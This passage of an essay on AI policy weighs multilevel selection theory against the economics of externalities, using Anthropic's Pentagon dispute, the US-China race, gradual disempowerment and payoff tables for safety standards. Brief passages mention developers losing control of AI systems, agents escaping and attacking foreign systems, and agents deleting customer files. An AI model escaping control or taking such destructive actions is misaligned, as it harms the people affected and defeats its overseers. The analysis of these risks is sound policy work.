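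The label's direct effect was narrower than its name suggests. In April, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not get defence contracts and that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Contractors could still use it for other work, and other government agencies could remain customers during the litigation.

Anthropic's executives have said that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in lost business and reputational damage, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The company was suing at the time, so it had a reason to emphasize the damage. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the appeals court also thought the company was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm". Both claims were predictions, and by September Anthropic was profitable and growing, though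 it might have grown faster without the dispute.

Some other customers may have avoided a supplier in trouble with the government, while others may have trusted it more for refusing. Comparing Claude's use at defence contractors and at similar companies with no Pentagon business, before and after the designation, could show the first effect. Finding the second would require knowing why new customers chose Claude, and neither measurement is public.

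When the Pentagon stops buying from a developer because of the developer's rules, that is selection by a customer, and it slows the developer's growth. The broader order to cut ties looks more like bargaining, because the threat could make Anthropic change its terms. If a rival loosened its restrictions after watching the dispute, that would count as transmission in the Price equation.

The two sides disagree about which of them was protecting the larger group. Anthropic's restrictions could protect people under surveillance, who don't choose the government's supplier. The government can reply that a military accountable to elected leaders should decide how to defend the country, and that a company's restrictions could put everyone at risk. The theory can describe how the penalty affects growth, but it can't determine who should make decisions about defense.

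### Slowing down and the race with China

By early September, people inside the leading labs were asking for a slower race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A common reply is that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead.

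The strength of this reply depends partly on the length of the lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to improve alignment. But if American developers are less than a year ahead, they can't slow down by that much on their own and stay in front. China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it couldn't get enough chips. Selling China more chips shortens the American lead, which leaves American developers less time to slow down.

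The value of being first also depends on the danger. Who builds powerful AI first matters a great deal if the main worry is that an authoritarian government will use it against other countries. Being first offers much less protection if the worry is that developers will lose control of their AI systems, as OpenAI briefly did in July.

Chinese developers made seven of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter in early November, so national industries do compete for users. But this doesn't show that American developers lost share because they were cautious, since price and open weights could also explain it. The argument about China is therefore a prediction about selection between countries, and so far it has mainly been used in bargaining over policy. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, no benefit is large enough to make costly safety spread when there are only two countries.

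At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what they called "Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its provisions. The accord creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Audits could help rivals trust one another, but a board has a duty to its company, so it is the wrong level for protecting outsiders. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That could remove a careful American developer's disadvantage against its American rivals, but it would not change what the United States or China gains by racing the other.

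A hotline between the two governments for AI incidents wouldn't change that either, but it could still be valuable in an emergency. For instance, if agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese systems, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate without a hotline to explain it.

In November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a worldwide "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

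These proposals address the right level, but calling for an agreement doesn't change any country's incentives. Independent checks could change them if they let each government see whether the other had slowed down. But in Han and colleagues' model of a race, such checks are enough only when the risk of a setback is high, so an agreement might also need penalties for cheating. Countries could punish cheating by withholding chips or market access, though a government is likely to hesitate if this would hurt its own companies.

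### Companies and states that need people less

Competition could also harm people without an attack or a race for military advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument begins with why these institutions serve people at all. People influence them deliberately by voting and by choosing what to buy, but institutions also depend on people's work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Companies have to pay workers, whose spending then determines what is worth producing. A state that depends on taxes on its citizens' work also has a reason to listen to them.

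If AI can do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, companies that keep close human oversight will fall behind rivals that let AI decide, and investors will move their money to those rivals. Companies and workers who expect automation will spend less on human skills, which makes automation even more attractive. The companies that gain can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so the state may not correct the problem. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to represent its citizens. Each company or state can gain by relying less on people, while people as a whole lose influence.

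People don't have to become poorer for this to happen. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 12 percent, workers' total income would double, but they would control a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

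*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account and similar ones for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. Recent progress makes that assumption more plausible than it was in early 2025. Axios noted large gains in science, coding and professional work from GPT-6 Astra alone. But better AI doesn't guarantee that institutions will stop serving people, which is a separate step in the argument.

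Norway is a counterexample to the idea that a state represents its citizens only if it depends on their labour. It earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. This suggests voters could protect their influence by passing laws on ownership, taxes and human oversight while governments still need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies will use their growing wealth to oppose such laws. A country that passes them could also lose business to one that doesn't, so national laws might settle the conflict among companies without settling the one among countries.

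Human oversight may not always be a disadvantage, either. A company whose agents delete a customer's files or attack another business can lose more than it saved by removing the people who approved their actions. The prediction that AI-run companies will displace the others is a claim about selection, but Kulveit and colleagues support it with reasoning about incentives. They don't measure how fast the two kinds of company grow. Researchers could test the prediction by following similar companies that delegate different amounts of decision-making to AI. They would need to record failures as well as growth, because a sample of surviving companies would leave out those ruined by delegation.

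## Whether multilevel selection adds anything to the economics of externalities

An economist could explain most of the conflicts described so far without mentioning evolution. A developer that delays a dangerous model bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will delay too rarely. Economists have studied this problem for a century and have remedies for it. If their theory predicts the same behavior and supports the same policies as multilevel selection theory, the latter may add only vocabulary.

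### The economist's case

An externality is an unpriced cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm others and subsidizing those that help them, so that decision-makers take these effects into account. Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people affected could also bargain. If bargaining cost nothing and everyone's legal rights were clear, they would agree on whatever arrangement was worth most in total. In practice bargaining is expensive, especially when a harm affects millions of people.

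Safety that protects everyone is also a public good. Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that society should keep adding to a public good until the last unit costs as much as it is worth to all its users together. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson explained why large groups usually provide less than this. Each member gets only a small share of the benefit from its contribution, so it waits for others to contribute unless it faces a penalty or gets a private reward.

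Suppose each of n developers can pay c for a safety measure whose total benefit, b, is split equally among all n. A developer that pays gets back b/n, so it will pay only if b/n is greater than c. But if everyone pays, each developer spends c and receives b, so all of them gain whenever b is greater than c. When c lies between b/n and b, no developer pays, even though all of them would be better off if everyone did.

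With five developers, a cost of $10 million and a total benefit of $30 million, one developer's net gain in millions of dollars is:

| | The other four pay | The other four don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | 20 | −4 |
| It doesn't pay | 24 | 0 |

Each developer is $4 million better off not paying, whatever the others do. All five therefore don't pay, and each ends up with nothing instead of $20 million.

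In the same example, a charge of more than $4 million for skipping the measure would make every developer pay for it. Pigou's charge would be $24 million, the value of the measure to the other four. The developers could also sign a contract, but each would prefer to stay out while the other four sign, so the contract should take effect only if all five sign. If there were only two developers, each would get back $15 million and would pay without any contract. If one of the five received 40 percent of the benefit, it would get back $12 million and pay for the measure alone, and the other four would benefit without paying.

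If the measure also protects the public, its total value rises but the developer's share stays at $6 million, which strengthens the case for a subsidy or a rule. The same calculation applies to countries deciding whether to join a treaty.

### The same complaint in biology

The biologists Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner made a similar complaint about group selection in 2007 and 2008. They argued that kin selection theory gives the same results, is easier to apply and causes less confusion. Pinker was harsher, writing that the concept "has no useful role to play in psychology or social science", in a passage quoted in Freethought Blogs' *Pinker explains Group Selection* (2012).

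The anthropologist Joseph Henrich replied that Pinker wanted to banish a modeling tool that had proved useful for separating the components of a selective process. This defense is modest, because a tool can be useful without revealing any new cause, but it is enough to answer the demand for a ban. A company can likewise sort its spending by department or by type of expense, and both lists are useful even though they have the same total.

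In *A Group Selection Perspective on Economic Behavior, Institutions and Organizations*, van den Bergh and Gowdy (2009) argue that kin selection and group selection are equivalent only in models where similar individuals end up in the same groups. Groups can also succeed or fail because their members share a common fate. However, models that look different may still make the same predictions. For AI developers, kin selection is hardly a rival theory anyway, because companies have no relatives in the ordinary sense. Economics is a more serious rival because people already use it to study companies.

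### Where the two theories meet

Bergstrom's *Evolution of Social Behavior* (2002) examines group selection from an economist's perspective. The five-developer example is what economists call a linear public goods game, which Bergstrom notes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had described in 1932. Bergstrom's condition for a dilemma is the one above, that c lies between b/n and b.

The evolutionary rule also matches the economic one when groups form at random. Safety spreads if b × F is greater than c, where F is the share of all variation that lies between groups. In random groups of n, F averages 1/n, as it did for the bacteria in their wells, so safety spreads if b/n is greater than c. A self-interested developer would pay for safety under the same condition.

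Long-lived groups seem to be an exception. Bergstrom describes John Maynard Smith's 1964 model, in which two mice colonize each haystack and their descendants stay until harvest. Timid mice die out in any haystack they share with aggressive ones, but a haystack with only timid mice produces 1 + K times as many descendants as one with aggressive mice. If K is 1.5, timid mice spread once they exceed two thirds of the population, but if K is less than 1, they always die out.

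Bergstrom explains that a long summer changes the game. When K is greater than 1, a mouse with a timid partner leaves more descendants by harvest if it is timid too, even though timid mice lose every direct contest with aggressive ones. Group selection in this model therefore doesn't have to overcome the founders' long-run interests.

The two theories do differ when there is only one group. If two developers share the $30 million benefit, one that pays $10 million gains $5 million overall, so an economist would expect it to pay. But its rival gains $15 million without paying, so if both use their gains to grow, the developer that paid grows less. The biologist Alan Grafen, whom Bergstrom quotes, called paying in such a case "a self-interested refusal to be spiteful".

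In Bergstrom's account, selection favors this kind of payment if there are many groups that form at random and soon dissolve. The AI industry is more like a single group that never dissolves, so F is zero and only relative growth matters. The textbook calculation may therefore overestimate safety when a few large developers dominate. But economists have studied relative success too. Mark Schaffer showed in 1989 that a firm that maximizes profit can lose out to a rival that gives up some of its own profit to reduce the first firm's profit by more. ProSocial World (2018), which promotes multilevel selection, takes its slogan for relative fitness, "life is graded on a curve", from the economist Robert Frank.

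Bergstrom sees a larger role for group selection in repeated games, where players can reward or punish past behavior. Suppose a country's developers all pay for safety and refuse to work with any developer that doesn't. If losing those partners costs more than the safety measure, no developer gains by breaking the rule alone. But if nobody pays and nobody punishes, no developer gains by paying alone. Economic theory allows both outcomes and often cannot predict which will occur. If countries with the better norm grow faster, or others copy them, that norm can spread without selection within each country working against it.

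This is probably the most valuable idea that economists can take from the theory, but the process may be slow. Bergstrom cites an estimate, based on how often New Guinea tribes died out, that a rare but beneficial custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to replace a common one. Copying successful neighbors is much faster, but there are few national AI industries to copy.

### Four things the simple calculation leaves out

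The five-developer calculation assumes that companies weigh costs against benefits. Selection can change an industry even if no company does this, as when average candor fell because the less candid of two chatbot developers grew faster.

Industrial economics already covers this. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets would select profitable firms even if their success was due to luck. In Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 model, firms discover how efficient they are only by operating, and then the efficient ones grow and the others leave. Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* presents a similar idea as part of an evolutionary account, but its author is unsure whether the account changes any policy advice. It wouldn't in the candor example, because a tax on the less candid developer would stop the decline if it closed the gap in growth, whether or not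 any manager responded to it.

Selection doesn't always favor the most profitable practices. *Generalized Darwinism, the Nature of Selection, and Market Efficiency* rejects Milton Friedman's claim that efficient markets imply profit-maximizing firms. It compares the way firms and employees choose each other to sexual selection, which can preserve traits that are wasteful for survival. An AI lab might similarly keep an expensive safety rule because the researchers it wants to hire like the rule. Labor economists can also explain this, since people often accept lower pay for a job they prefer.

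Assortment is more likely to be something multilevel selection adds. Some economic models treat an industry as many copies of one average firm, which leaves no variation for selection to act on. Jovanovic's model has firms that differ, but it doesn't divide them into groups that share a benefit. Suppose there are many countries with five developers each, and each safety measure costs its developer $10 million and produces a benefit, b, of $30 million that stays within the country. If careful developers are scattered at random, F is 0.2 and b × F is $6 million, which is less than the cost, so they lose ground. If they cluster so that F is 0.5, b × F is $15 million and they gain ground, even though the costs and the number of careful developers are the same.

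Economists also have theories of clustering. In 1956 Charles Tiebout described how households sort themselves into towns that offer the public services they want, and in 1965 James Buchanan analyzed clubs that share a good among members and exclude everyone else. F therefore combines the effects of a known cause, sorting, into one number that researchers can compare with the ratio of cost to benefit. Bergstrom also shows that when groups can recognize cooperators only imperfectly, both cooperators and free riders persist. A club of careful AI developers that relied on imperfect audits might likewise survive without driving careless developers out of business.

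An effect can also change sign from one level to the next. Suppose a developer hides a fault that rival models share, and gains $5 million while domestic rivals lose $2 million and foreign rivals lose $18 million. The developer's country is $3 million better off, but the world is $15 million worse off. An economist can get these results without a theory of selection, by adding up gains and losses over wider groups.

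Johnson, Price and Van Vugt (2013), in *Darwin's invisible hand*, claim that economists have missed one such change of sign. Firms are groups, so competition between them should favor employees who put the firm ahead of themselves, whereas economists often liken market competition to natural selection among self-interested individuals. Their own summary, ProSocial World's *Darwin’s Invisible Hand* (2013), concludes that firms should align the interests of individuals and the group. Economists who study contracts, promotions and monitoring give much the same advice. Employees also usually outlive the firms they work for and take their habits to the next job, which weakens selection between firms. Darwinian Business' *ATCG* (2016) reports that Price and Johnson have elsewhere argued that group selection theory adds no advantages.

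Greater loyalty could also help a company hide the shared fault. Van den Bergh and Gowdy are right that economists usually treat a firm as one individual, but analyzing what happens inside the firm doesn't remove the externality outside it.

Economists also model entry and splitting. In Hugo Hopenhayn's 1992 model, firms continually enter and leave an industry, and Klepper and Thompson's model explains why managers leave to found competitors. An evolutionary account also covers whether new labs inherit their founders' attitude to safety and whether a split raises F. Economists could add both questions to their models, but they have had little reason to when the models were built to explain productivity or profit.

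### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and pastures. She found that lasting arrangements tended to have eight features: clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for the people affected, accountable monitors, penalties that grow with repeated offenses, cheap ways to settle disputes, outside recognition of the community's right to govern itself, and several levels of organization for larger resources.

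*From Firms to Computation* gives the example of lobster fishers in Maine, who defend informal territories. They first warn an intruder verbally. If that fails, they interfere with the intruder's traps, then destroy the gear, and may finally exclude the intruder from the area.

Harré models such penalties with a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting therefore saves a year whatever the other prisoner does. Harré adds a penalty for defecting that grows with each earlier defection. If it grows by 0.4 years each time, it reaches 1.2 years after three defections, which is more than the year saved by defecting.

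This is a Pigouvian charge that rises with each offense. Ostrom showed who might set and enforce it when a community doesn't want to rely on the state. Her findings came from studying real institutions, so they don't depend on multilevel selection.

Harré adds a selection process in which rules spread between firms according to how well people and AI agents perform under them, minus the cost of running the rules. But his formula has no term for outsiders, so a rule that only protected the public would count as a cost with no benefit, and selection would eliminate it. Harré also concedes that his policy recommendations are "not very different" from existing ones for preventing externalities.

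AI developers only partly meet Ostrom's conditions. Lobster fishers can see a stranger's traps and suffer themselves if the lobsters disappear, whereas developers train models out of one another's sight, and much of the harm could fall on other people. Independent evaluators inside each company could help with monitoring. Giving everyone affected a say would be much harder, because those people could live anywhere.

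### What selection leaves out

Fitness doesn't measure welfare, so a harmful product can have high fitness. If a safety measure cost $40 million and prevented $30 million of harm, society would be better off without it, but a rule about growth rates couldn't show this. Economists estimate what benefits are worth to people and compare them with the costs. Their estimates are weak for rare disasters and for people not yet born, and willingness to pay gives more weight to the rich. Still, the estimates help economists judge whether a practice is worth having, which selection theory can't do because it only predicts whether the practice will spread.

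Without prices, it is also hard to say how strong a policy should be. The b × F rule can show how much extra growth careful developers need to stop losing ground, but not whether that growth is worth its cost. In *Economic cosmology*, Collins describes a paper with this gap. Gowdy and colleagues argue that group selection once held self-interest in check and that regulation must now do so, but Collins notes that they give no further details.

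Unlike hens and bacteria, developers can foresee a race and try to prevent it, for example by signing contracts. Anthropic's revised safety policy, the proposals for shared limits and the arguments about conditional pauses all depend on what companies expect their rivals to do. Game theory and Coase's account of bargaining deal with these expectations directly. In the Price equation, by contrast, any resulting change to a model counts as transmission, whatever the reason for it.

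Van den Bergh and Gowdy warn that economic policies designed for purely self-interested people may fail where group norms influence behavior. If a developer's staff refuse to release an unsafe model because they think it is wrong, a modest charge for releasing it could lead them to see the decision as a matter of expense rather than morality. Behavioral economists study this danger, so it supports improving economic models at least as much as it supports using multilevel selection.

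Supporters of a multilevel economics argue more broadly that selection among units at a given level leads those units to take account of externalities among their parts, as selection between beehives leads bees to work for the hive. This describes well how organized groups can arise, but it also shows how easily multilevel selection theory and the economics of externalities translate into each other.

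### A uniform safety standard

The two theories could lead to different advice about a law that sets the same safety standard for every developer. In the five-developer example, a law requiring everyone to pay would raise each developer's gain from zero to $20 million. But a uniform standard makes developers more alike, and van den Bergh and Gowdy note that selection between groups has less scope when the groups are more alike. Someone who expected careful developers to outgrow careless ones might therefore want to preserve the differences between them.

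Suppose four developers start with equal use, and safe models account for 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of their use, respectively. Their use grows by factors of 1.26, 1.30, 1.34 and 1.38 a year if customers favor safety, or by the same factors in reverse order if safety slows growth. The table shows safe models' share of the industry's total use under different rules. It assumes that a developer that a rule brings up to 70 percent grows as fast as one that was already at 70 percent.

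| Rule | At the start | After five years if safety speeds growth | After five years if safety slows growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 60% | 63.8% | 56.2% |
| At least 70% | 75% | 75.6% | 74.4% |
| Exactly 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The minimum standard does better than no standard in both cases. It reduces the five-year gain from selection from 3.8 percentage points to 0.6, but it adds 15 points immediately. Without it, the industry would need about 22 years to reach 75 percent, even if customers favored safety.

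A weak standard could do harm, however. A 50 percent minimum would raise the average to 65 percent if the two safest developers kept their current practices. But customers and recruits might decide that any developer meeting the standard was safe enough, and stop rewarding those that did more. If the two safest developers then relaxed to the minimum, the average would fall to 50 percent, lower than in either case without a standard.

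The need to experiment is a better reason to keep developers different. Suppose four ways of testing a model catch 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of dangerous faults, but nobody knows which method is which. A regulator that picked one at random and required everyone to use it could expect to catch 55 percent. If each developer used a different method for a year, the average would also be 55 percent, but the regulator could then require the one that catches 70 percent. Harré makes a similar case for letting several overlapping authorities try different rules, which he thinks would also make it harder for a powerful company to control all the authorities.

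But the regulator learns by comparing results and doesn't have to wait for the developer with the best test to outgrow the others. Customers may never notice which method missed a fault. If the faults are very rare, a year of results may include too few of them to compare the methods, and the regulator may have to rely on deliberate tests. Economists already tend to prefer rules that require a result over rules that prescribe a method, because companies can then look for better or cheaper ways to comply.

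Economists have their own objection to uniform standards, which is that developers' costs differ. If the safety measure is worth $30 million but would cost one developer $40 million, forcing that developer to adopt it wastes $10 million. Under Pigou's charge of $24 million, that developer would pay the charge and skip the measure, while any developer that could adopt it for less than $30 million would do so. The charge solves the free-rider problem while allowing developers with different costs to make different choices.

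The charge works only if the regulator can estimate the harm, which is difficult for catastrophic risks. Making developers pay after a disaster also deters too little when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for, as the legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984. A strict minimum is therefore easier to justify for catastrophic risks, while charges or liability may be enough for smaller harms that courts can measure.

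The economists' advice is better supported here. The free-rider problem follows from simple assumptions about who bears the burden of safety and who benefits, whereas nobody has measured whether careful AI developers outgrow careless ones because of their safety. If they don't, preserving the differences between developers could make the industry less safe. Selection theory is still useful for showing the risk of weak minimum standards and of rules that limit how far developers can exceed them. California's SB 53 has each developer write its own safety framework, which avoids imposing a single method, but it sets no common minimum for how safe those frameworks must be.
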